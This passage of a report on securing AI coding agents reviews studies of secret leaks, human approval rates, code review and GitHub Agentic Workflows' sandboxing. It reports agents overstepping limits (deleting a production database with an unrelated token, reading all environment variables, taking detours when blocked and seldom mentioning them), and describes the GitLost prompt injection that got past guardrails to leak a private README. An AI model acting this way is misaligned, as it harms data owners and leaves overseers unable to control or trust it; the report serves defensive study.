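Apiiro's commercial interest is less of a concern here than Glow's, because others have confirmed the problem. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, describes a separate search in which the security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages. Lakera found the file in 428 packages, and 33 of those files, about one in 13, contained live credentials. This share is higher than Apiiro's, but the sample was much smaller and the packages may differ from ordinary repositories. Before Apiiro's study, a security specialist at ironPeak had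 described making the same mistake with his own passwords. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, acknowledged that the program did not filter out secrets and said the team was considering a simple scan for them.

The leak resulted from how Anthropic designed the feature. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the full command to a file in the project by default. Saving exact commands is useful because approving one command gives the agent less freedom than approving a whole family of them. But the approval can be exact without containing a password if the command refers to the password by the name of an environment variable. Teams should not rely on scanners to find mistakes afterwards. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, because a password inside a command can look like an ordinary word.

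### Do agents make leaks more common?

People published passwords by mistake long before they used agents. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* cites GitGuardian's count of 29 million secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaks of keys for AI services rose by 81%. Leaks grew while the use of agents was growing, but GitGuardian's total includes code that people wrote without AI, and leaks of AI keys would also rise because more programs now use AI services.

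Apiiro's 1.1% is the share of published settings files that contain a secret, not a leak rate for AI-assisted commits. It excludes developers whose files stayed on their own computers. To find out whether agents make leaks more likely, researchers would have to compare commits made with and without an agent in similar projects, counting secrets the same way in both. They would also have to separate secrets that an agent wrote into the code from those that a tool saved in the background, because the two need different fixes.

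### Secrets that an agent reads

A secret can also leave a company through an agent's prompts, even if nobody publishes it. In November 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an agent that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The agent had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included passwords for production systems and tokens for a personnel system.

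A code review requires none of these secrets. On a separate machine without them, the agent could have searched just as widely and found nothing valuable. Warning the agent in one session might not have helped in the next, because the model does not remember earlier sessions on its own.

This is weaker evidence than Apiiro's file count because it is a single case and relies partly on the agent's own admission. Models can give inaccurate accounts of what they did, so a log of the agent's tool calls would be more reliable. TechRadar also tags the article with AI Scout, a product from the security company NordLayer. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes AI Scout as a way for companies to monitor employees' use of AI, and reports like the tagged article help to sell such products.

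In another case, secrets leaked without the agent having to search for anything. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes how a security researcher caught xAI's Grok Build uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. A key and a database password planted for the test appeared unaltered in the captured traffic. Sonar sells tools that check code, but planting secrets is a sound method because the tester knows exactly what to look for. A more careful model would not have prevented the leak, because the product sent the whole repository regardless of what the task required.

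### Deleted data and unwanted changes

A company can partly undo a leak by replacing the leaked password, but deleted data may be gone for good. *AI agents security for developers*, daily.dev's summary of a GitGuardian article, mentions an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. Even a developer watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it. The agent used a token that was unrelated to its work and had far more permissions than necessary.

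GitHub tries to prevent such accidents by not letting its own agents start irreversible changes without a person involved. Copilot, for example, can open a pull request but cannot commit directly to the main branch. This protects the repository, but not a database whose password is stored on a developer's laptop, because an agent running there can use the password without going through GitHub.

One deletion is little evidence of how often agents destroy data during small tasks, so the case is mainly a warning about giving agents too much access. Unwanted changes are much better documented and usually minor. For example, Liu and colleagues counted unnecessary edits to documentation, which a reviewer can reject.

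### Do agents look for another way?

In several of these accidents, the agent seems to have been unable to complete a task in the expected way and then found another way that its permissions allowed. The screenshot leak is the clearest example because Glow recorded the agent's reasoning. The missing configuration file is another, though there is less evidence for it. The deleted database may also be an example, since the token was unrelated to the agent's work, but that alone does not show that the agent tried a proper route first. McDaniel claims more broadly that agents use every credential they can find.

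The tendency of agents to work around obstacles explains some of the accidents, but not the one with the best evidence. It does not explain the saved passwords or Grok Build's uploads. In both cases, the software stored or sent the data as its makers had designed it to, so an agent that stopped at every obstacle would have leaked just as much.

Agents are useful partly because they look for another way when their first approach fails. The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, for example, tracked down a test folder that had moved. Some agents stop instead, as the OpenFeature triage agent did when it could not see its ticket and reported the task as incomplete.

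These cases don't show how often agents take a harmful detour, because security companies look for leaks and publish the ones they find, and an agent that asks for help leaves no leak to find. A fair test would remove the expected route from many ordinary tasks and count how often agents ask for help, give up or find another way, and how often that other way crosses a boundary the user cares about.

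In the closest work, by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents seldom mentioned an outdated location in the final message. If agents mention riskier detours as rarely, a developer who reads only that message may not learn of them. A team that removes an agent's access to one system should therefore check what else the agent can access. If the lamp shop removes the password for its test database but leaves the production password in the same file, an agent that still has to look up an order might use the production password.

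## Does human approval catch what the agent gets wrong?

A limited deployment relies on a person to notice the agent's mistakes before they take effect, but people catch only some of them. They seem to do worst when they approve many small requests in a row. Even when they review a finished change, how much they catch depends on the time and information they have.

### Two ways to stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* gives the example of an agent that links a small visual change to an unrelated ticket. The link looks authoritative, so the developer accepts it. Other agents then summarise the change using the wrong ticket and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

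Approval fatigue can affect even a reviewer who doesn't trust the agent. After fifty harmless requests, she expects the next one to be harmless and clicks "yes" to get back to work. Attackers could exploit both fatigue and misplaced trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Asking people for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but it won't stop them from believing a wrong summary.

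### Requests to run a command

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request among the harmless ones.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

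The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have approved requests quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated check that replaces most of these requests. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the 13.6% rate, they would still miss most of them.

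*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests show only the raw command on a single line. A command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not shown what the command would do to the files; some reports involved both. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval requests prevented damage.

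People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, and the user has to read only one. Some users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, so 39% is not the share of plans with mistakes.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or turned off approval requests for shell commands. The Singapore Consensus reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the agent's overall direction instead of each step. This could work well for a long programming task, but it wouldn't help prevent a database deletion that takes nine seconds.

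### Reviews of finished code

A reviewer of a pull request can see the whole change and read it when she has time. The evidence on how well people review agents' code is less direct, because most studies measure attention, opinions or comments instead of the bugs that reviewers miss.

Telling reviewers that AI was involved doesn't necessarily make them stricter. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note stated whether the code's author had used AI, but this had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or number of comments. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers later required at least one comment.

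Engineers did rate the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a principal engineer instead of a junior one. The experiment did not include code written by an agent on its own. But an agent on a developer's laptop often works under her login, so her reputation may make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some parts to a language model. Participants looked at those parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. Their eyes still moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. They did not measure whether the extra time helped anyone find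 the faults.

Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that 96% of more than 1,100 developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it. Sonar sells automated code review, which the same post recommends as the solution. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because few developers would say they fully trust a colleague's code either, and the other 52% may include many who usually check.

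In a smaller survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that 25% read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though most experienced programmers could probably say the same about code written by people. It is more worrying that only 26.7% used unit tests to check AI code, while 73.3% ran it and looked at the output. At the lamp shop, a developer who tries the delivery page on 10 March will see a sensible date and may never discover that the page shows a wrong one on 31 January.

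Many agents' pull requests receive no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from other agents. A maintainer may still have read some of these changes and approved them without commenting.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers visibly took part at almost the same rate, in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The content of their comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's. A team that counts every human comment as a sign of careful review would therefore overestimate how much its reviewers check.

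### What happened when Meta showed reviewers more

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that takes a human reviewer's comment and writes the requested correction. The code's author can then accept or ignore the correction. Before a wider release, Meta ran a randomised trial to check that the tool did not slow down reviews.

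When reviewers could see the AI's corrections, code spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers also spent more time looking at each change, though the paper gives two figures for that increase, 5.5% and 6.7%. They felt responsible for checking corrections the AI had based on their comments, so they reviewed its code as well as their colleague's.

Meta then hid the corrections from reviewers by default, though they could still open them. In a second trial, review times did not increase significantly. Authors accepted corrections for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial. A later model, which Meta had trained on its own code and reviews, raised this to 19.7%. With this model, authors accepted 28.7% of the corrections they saw.

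The low acceptance rates suggest that these authors did not simply accept whatever the AI offered, although Meta could not detect every correction that they copied and then altered. The reviewers in the first trial did not show automation bias either, and they slowed down because they were checking the corrections. Hiding the corrections from reviewers saved that time by leaving the first check to the author. Meta measured how long reviews took but not how many faults got through, so the trials can't show whether the reviewers' extra checking was useful.

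### More code for the same reviewers

Even careful reviewers have limited time, and agents have given them more to read. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* covers more than 500 organisations that use DX, a platform for measuring developers' work. Pull requests nearly doubled in size in a year, and review turnaround got worse. Documentation quality clearly improved, as did developers' ratings of how easy the code was to understand and modify, but their confidence that a change would not break anything fell by 6.1%.

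DX sells the tools that its report recommends for tracking such problems, and its sample is its own customers. More than 90% of developers in the industry now use AI, so DX had no suitable comparison group of developers who don't. The review turnaround figure also comes from developers' survey answers. Part of the decline may be impatience, as an Etsy executive suggests in the report, since a day's wait for a review feels longer when the code took ten minutes to write.

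The widely repeated figure of a 91% increase in review time comes from Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering work, though people often credit it to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, its 2025 study covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. This shows that review time rose along with AI use, but not that AI caused the whole increase.

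DORA published its own survey, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), two months later. Its main chart covers ten outcomes, including code quality and burnout, but not review time. The confusion probably arose from articles such as Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which presents the two sets of findings side by side.

That article also gives newer figures from 22,000 developers. Median time in review rose by 441%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Faros warns that the two datasets have different compositions, so the jump from 91% to 441% is not a reliable trend. If the figures are roughly right, some changes now wait much longer for review, while more skip it entirely.

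### When one agent checks another

A team whose reviewers can't keep up may have a second agent review the first one's code. This helps less if the two agents miss the same faults.

Suppose agents at the lamp shop produce 100 faulty changes in a year, and the shop has two checks that each miss 20% of faults. The first check lets 20 faulty changes through. If the second check's misses are unrelated to the first's, it misses 20% of those 20, so four faulty changes pass both checks. If both checks miss exactly the same faults, all 20 pass and the second check adds nothing. So a team can't use the two miss rates alone to calculate how many faulty changes will pass both checks.

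Two copies of one model are likely to share some blind spots because they learned from the same data. Different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong information. Suppose a ticket lists the discount for orders of "more than ten lamps", but the shop's website lists it for ten or more. An agent will write the wrong condition, and any reviewer who trusts the ticket will approve it. To catch the error, the shop needs a reviewer, human or agent, who has read the website.

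Some evidence suggests that human and automated checks tend to miss the same errors. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, 17.9% of the bugs escaped both the human reviewers and the best agent, compared with about 14% if their misses had been independent. Misses also overlapped in Anthropic's test. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of these. They would have caught about 16 if the misses had been independent.

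Evidence on having one agent review another's code is more limited. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming contest problems and review each other's solutions as well as their own. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original solution or a rewrite as the final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
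|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Codex fixed almost two thirds of its own faulty solutions, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Claude fixed somewhat more of them, but it was also the stronger programmer, so the difference may reflect ability rather than independence. When reviewing Claude's solutions, Codex fixed no more than Claude did and broke many more. The numbers are small, and at least one of the fixes only removed formatting that had prevented the program from running. Xiang and colleagues also did not test whether two reviewers of the same solution miss the same faults, which the lamp shop would need to know.

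A reviewing agent that can only comment could still persuade the author to break working code. Its comments could also reassure a human reviewer, who might then read less carefully, making the human check less independent of the automated one. A team could reduce that dependence by having the reviewer read the change before seeing the agent's comments, although this would take more of the reviewer's time.

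Developers do not seem to merge pull requests automatically after an agent reviews them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests. Developers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. More of those reviewed only by agents were abandoned. People may choose to review the more promising changes, so the gap doesn't show that human review improved the code.

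### Why keep the approval step?

A check can be worthwhile even if it misses most faults, as long as it takes little time and the faults it catches are serious. Even a 14% chance of stopping a command that would delete the lamp shop's order history is worth a few seconds of a developer's time. It isn't worth much more than that if she has to answer sixty requests a day to get it, and the shop should not treat her approval as its main protection.

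Reviews of finished changes probably stop far more errors than this. Almost a third of the agents' pull requests reviewed only by people were not merged, though some probably for reasons other than mistakes. Reviewers may also know things the agent does not, such as why a colleague rejected the same idea last year.

Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the change, which can affect how carefully people work. Meta's reviewers checked the AI's corrections because they felt responsible for them. In Reock's report, Eirini Kalliamvakou, a research adviser at GitHub, says engineers rely less on agents when a change is risky or hard to undo, because they feel accountable for what they release. A company can't discipline an agent or count on it to remember an incident a year later, so it has good reason to make a named person responsible for the decision.

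But responsibility doesn't help a reviewer see what a one-line command will do, or give her time to read a pull request twice as long as last year's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) argues that teams should judge generated code partly by whether their way of working lets people understand and verify it. If the lamp shop makes a developer answer for every change but gives her ten minutes to read a thousand lines, holding her responsible won't make the payment page break less often.

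## Which technical limits work, and what do they cost?

A team can limit an agent by telling it not to do something or by using software to prevent it. Instructions are easy to write and agents usually follow them, but text written by an outsider can override them. Software limits still hold when someone has deceived the model, but they take more work to set up, and some also block information or tools that the agent needs.

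### Limits in the prompt and limits in the settings

A workflow file in GitHub Agentic Workflows starts with settings that specify what starts the agent and what it can access, and the system enforces them. The text below the settings tells the agent in ordinary language what to do. Khelifi and colleagues classified the instructions in this text in 288 files. In 76.7% of the files, the instructions limited the agent's work, such as by specifying which files or repositories it could change. Only 9.4% of the files had instructions about prompt injection, and 7.3% (21 files) had instructions about secrets or other confidential information.

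These figures don't show how well the teams protect their workflows, because the researchers left out the settings. A file that never mentions passwords may belong to an agent that can't access any. A limit that exists only in the instructions is a greater concern. One of Elastic's workflows tells the agent that it can edit files locally but must not push changes to the repository. GitHub's system also denies the agent permission to push by default. If a team copied the same instruction into an ordinary CI workflow with a write token, nothing else would prevent the agent from pushing.

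Agents follow most instructions, as Xu and Wu found when written rules conflicted with existing code. That is reliable enough for a coding style preference, but not for a rule that protects the lamp shop's payment code, because an attacker can keep filing tickets until the agent breaks the rule.

A team can also state a limit in both the text instructions and the settings. In a Microsoft workflow that triages comments, the agent's instructions are to post at most one comment, and a setting blocks a second. Khelifi and colleagues recommend settings for firm limits and text for matters of judgement. For instance, a team could not use a setting to make a triage agent recognise a delivery date of 31 February as a bug.

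### Inside GitHub's system

In an ordinary GitHub workflow, all the programs on the runner share the same access. GitHub warns that even a secret that the workflow inserts directly into a command, instead of storing it in an environment variable, ends up in a script on the runner's disk. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how Agentic Workflows divide up this shared space. The designers assume that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, because of either a bug or planted instructions.

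The first checks run before the agent starts, when a compiler turns the team's file into an ordinary workflow. In strict mode, the default, the compiler rejects settings that would give the agent direct write access or very broad network access. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it also ties each ready-made step to an exact version, a precaution that few teams take by hand. These checks catch common oversights, but a setting they allow may still be unwise.

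The system then cleans up the text of the ticket or pull request that started the run. It blanks out links to sites the team hasn't approved and shortens very long texts. It turns hidden comments into ordinary text instead of deleting them, so the agent still reads them. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, deleting hidden comments stopped every attack that had otherwise succeeded. The clean-up also can't ensure that everything the agent reads later is safe. GitHub cautions that data from its read-only tools can still manipulate the model.

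Another filter controls whose text those tools return. In a public repository, the default allows only text from owners, members and collaborators, which keeps out most planted instructions. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the filter still lets through text from a hijacked maintainer's account and can't prevent leaks from one repository to another.

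The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner. It can use the runner's compilers and other programs, but it can change only a few of the runner's folders, and empty folders hide some of the others. This prevents a deceived agent from interfering with the rest of the system, unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the container software or the operating system. But it may not prevent a repeat of what probably happened to Cline. According to GitHub, the agent's job restores a cache before the agent runs and saves it afterwards, so a team still has to check whether a release job uses the same cache.

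The keys for GitHub and other services stay outside the container, in a gateway that carries out the agent's permitted requests. For the agents that support it, a proxy (a program that passes messages on) holds the model key. With this setup, the file-reading flaw that Microsoft found in Claude's GitHub Action would probably not have exposed the model key, because the key would not have been in the agent's environment. However, the agent can still use whatever access the keys give. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A malicious program there couldn't copy the model key, but it might be able to run up charges by sending requests through the proxy.

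A firewall lets the agent contact only listed addresses, so the agent can't send anything valuable it finds straight to an attacker's server. But the firewall doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a permitted site, and most agents need access to GitHub. GitHub also excludes covert channels, or hidden ways of passing data, from the attacks the system is meant to stop.

### Checking changes before they happen

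With staged writes, the agent only saves its requested changes to a file. After it finishes, software checks the file against fixed rules. It discards kinds of change the team hasn't allowed, enforces caps such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unapproved links. A second AI agent also checks the requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of the team's rules. Separate jobs then make the approved changes, each with only the permissions for its own kind of change. For example, the job that adds labels can't change the code.

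A deceived agent therefore can't push code or flood a project with issues, but it can still request one permitted change with harmful content. The software removes only exact copies of secrets that the workflow file refers to. It would miss a customer's address, or a password a developer left in the code.

The second agent might catch either of these, but it normally runs on the same AI model as the first and may miss the same things. It is also given only the saved requests and the original task, not the live repository, so it may not detect that a sentence came from a private file.

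A team can also configure the AI check to warn instead of block. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request for Agentic Workflows itself, reports several test runs, including one in which the AI check produced no verdict. Because the workflow was in warning mode, it still opened a new pull request, with a notice that a person had to review it. A team that relies on the check should make sure that the run stops if the check fails.

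The system also keeps logs at each boundary. The firewall records which addresses the agent tried to reach, the proxy records requests to the model, and the gateway records tool use. Logs don't prevent a leak, but they let a team find out what happened without relying on the agent's description of it. GitHub deletes old logs, so a team that wants to investigate an incident months later has to save copies.

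### How GitLost got private text into a public comment

In July 2026, the security company Noma showed how a workflow on this system could still leak private material. The workflow Levi describes started when an issue was assigned, then read the issue and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. In a public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. Once an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README of a private repository and posted its contents publicly.

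The repositories in the demonstration belonged to Noma, so no customer lost data. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing it. GitHub had guardrails meant to stop such a leak, but Noma got past them by rewording the request.

Most of the system's other protections didn't apply to this attack. The tools used the key on the agent's behalf, so it didn't need to steal one, and it could publish on GitHub without contacting an outside server. It was allowed to post comments, and a single comment would not exceed any useful cap. The README contained no key for the software to remove. If the AI check ran, it let the comment through.

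The leak was possible because the agent had read access to other private repositories. A workflow doesn't have this access by default. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, a team has to add a token or an app to get it. The `allowed-repos` setting can restrict the agent to named repositories, but it defaults to "all", meaning every repository the token can open. A developer who wanted the agent to read one extra repository could therefore add a broad token, forget to set `allowed-repos` and give the agent access to every repository the token covers.

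Levi told SC Media that the danger comes from a mismatch between an agent's permissions and its inputs (*SC Media's 'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*). In Noma's test, the agent had permissions across the whole organisation and took input from the public. The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate warns of the same mismatch, using a hypothetical ticket agent as an example.

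Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, but it could also be described as a configuration mistake. Both descriptions are partly right, because a team has to add the token that grants the access, but the default of "all" makes that decision riskier than it looks. Levi and his colleagues proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported at the time that GitHub had not added one and had not responded to questions from The Register.

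GitHub restricts custom tokens in public repositories to prevent such leaks. On 12 July, six days after Noma published its findings, GitHub merged a setting that lets teams turn this protection off. The pull request doesn't mention GitLost. In strict mode, the compiler blocks teams from turning the protection off completely, but they can still exempt individual tools from part of it. Teams should therefore now get the setup Noma tested only if they explicitly choose it.

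Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), advises teams to treat everything in such an agent's private repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public". This is a sensible assumption for an agent that answers strangers in public, but too pessimistic for one that can't publish anything.

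### Permissions for the lamp shop's four tasks

The lamp shop's pilots gave all four agents more access than they needed. Like the joint guidance, GitHub advises against broad access, and it recommends granting each token only the repositories and permissions its purpose requires. The shop could move the agents to GitHub Agentic Workflows and apply this advice with the following settings for each task.

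| Setting | Website reviews | Library tickets | Payment tests | Warehouse documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories it can read | Website only | Library only | Payment system only | Warehouse software only |
| Material it can read | Code and pull requests | Issues | Code | Code |
| Whose text it accepts | People with access to the repository | Anyone | People with access to the repository | People with access to the repository |
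| Running the shop's code | No | No | Yes, in the container | No |
| Network access beyond GitHub and the model | None | None | Package downloads | None |
| Changes it can request | Three comments per run | Three labels per ticket, from a fixed list | One pull request, test files only | One pull request, documentation only |

None of the agents can access secrets, and a person still has to merge every pull request. The first row's limit to the current repository requires an explicit setting, because GitHub's tools can otherwise read every public repository as well.

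For the website, the shop can't use the setting GitHub Next suggests for review agents, because it hides all unmerged content and an agent that reviews pull requests has to read the proposed change. That setting suits an agent that checks existing code. The shop can use the next level down, "approved", because the filter treats everything in a private repository as approved. However, a customer's email that an employee had pasted into a pull request would also reach the agent as approved content.

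The ticket agent is the hardest to protect with a filter. GitHub Next suggests excluding people with no history on the platform, but that could shut out a customer reporting her first bug. A maintainer can let individual tickets through with a label or an emoji reaction, but anyone who has read a ticket to approve it could have sorted it too. The shop therefore has to accept text from anyone and limit what the agent can reach and do. GitHub says its tools include access to code and pull requests by default, so the shop has to narrow them to issues. If no other program acts on the labels, a successful attack would then do little more than apply a wrong label.

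The test-writing agent depends most on the container because it has to run code. The keys for the cloud account and the release system belong in a separate job. Limiting the pull request to test files prevents the agent from changing the payment code to make a test pass, but not from writing a test that passes only while a bug remains. The shop should also use a fresh machine for each run, which would keep the agent from finding files left by earlier jobs. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends this for companies that use their own runners with public repositories, but it would also help with the private payment system.

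The documentation agent's task changes the least, but the developer has to stop running it under his own login and personal plan. In GitHub's system, the agent can read only the warehouse code and can't change the program it describes. It can't run the examples it writes either, so a developer has to test them.

The shop can try all of these settings without risk to its repositories by using GitHub's preview mode, which runs the agent normally but shows its changes instead of making them. This would reveal missing permissions and unnecessary comments, but a week of previews without a hostile ticket wouldn't show how the agent responds to one.

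### The work of setting limits

The settings take time to write and maintain. Their median length was 58 lines in the files Khelifi and colleagues collected. The researchers also followed 43 projects for four months after each adopted the system. In the median project, 74.5% of the later changes touched the settings and 50.0% touched the written instructions (some touched both). Across all projects, 71.7% of changes in the fourth month affected only the settings. The settings also cover schedules and the choice of model, so only part of this work concerns security.

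Some teams save effort by using a workflow file from another project. Of 365 projects with workflow files, 108 relied on at least one stored in someone else's repository. An update to the original file can introduce new permissions, so Khelifi and colleagues advise teams to check what has changed before they adopt a new version.

GitHub is also still developing the system. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which defines how staged writes work, was a working draft at version 1.29.8 in October 2026. A small team will probably need to revisit its settings, and one that can't spare the time may be safer with a simpler agent that needs fewer settings.

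### Blocked downloads and broken tools

A firewall can stop a program from building, because most software depends on packages from other sites. In one test run in GitHub's pull request, the build failed and the firewall had blocked the site that Go projects download packages from. The log doesn't show why the build failed, but the blocked site is a likely cause. In another run, the firewall blocked six Google addresses and the agent still passed all twelve core tests. Developers therefore have to work out which blocked addresses matter.

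GitHub reduces this work with ready-made lists of sites for common languages, such as Python. The lamp shop could use one for its test-writing agent. But a deceived agent could send data to any permitted site or download something harmful from it, so the shop shouldn't use the lists for agents that never install packages.

Containers can also break coding agents, because many of them, GitHub notes, rely on full access to the machine. Reinstalling every compiler inside the container would duplicate work and require even more network access. GitHub instead lets the agent use the programs already on the runner and makes most of the files read-only. This keeps more agents working but isolates them less than an empty container would.

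### Missing information and weaker results

Filters can remove information the agent needs. If a customer reports a bug by linking to a screenshot or an error log on another site, the agent sees only a note that the system removed the link. If the project keeps the default author filter, the agent may not see a stranger's report at all, as happened to the triage agent at OpenFeature. GitHub Next recommends starting with the stricter filter, reading the record of what it removed, and relaxing it if necessary.

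According to GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance, filtering can also lower the cost of later agents in a busy public repository by greatly reducing the text they have to process.

Limiting what an agent can do can also make its work worse. The lamp shop's ticket agent can't run code, so it would probably be less accurate than the full version of the triage agent that Ran and colleagues tested. For the website, a cap of three comments would probably cause some bugs to be missed, as it did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Neither test was designed to measure how security limits affect an agent's work, so they are only a rough guide.

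The ban on running code matters more than the comment cap, because the ticket agent reads text written by strangers. The cap saves developers' time but adds little security, so the shop can raise it if reviewers want to see more comments. If the shop needs better triage, it could let the agent reproduce bugs in a container with no keys and no network access except to the model. This would recover some of the lost accuracy but require more setup.

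The shop would also lose the comparison between public complaints and those staff have recorded privately, which was the reason for the broad token. It could restore most of that comparison by running a second agent inside the private website repository, if that is where staff keep their records. By default, GitHub's tools can read public repositories from there without an extra token, and the agent's comments go to the repository where it runs. The shop would have to let strangers' tickets through the author filter, and the agent would still combine their text with private data and the ability to post, which Meta's Agents Rule of Two warns against. But only employees would see its comments, and one of them would have to write the public reply.
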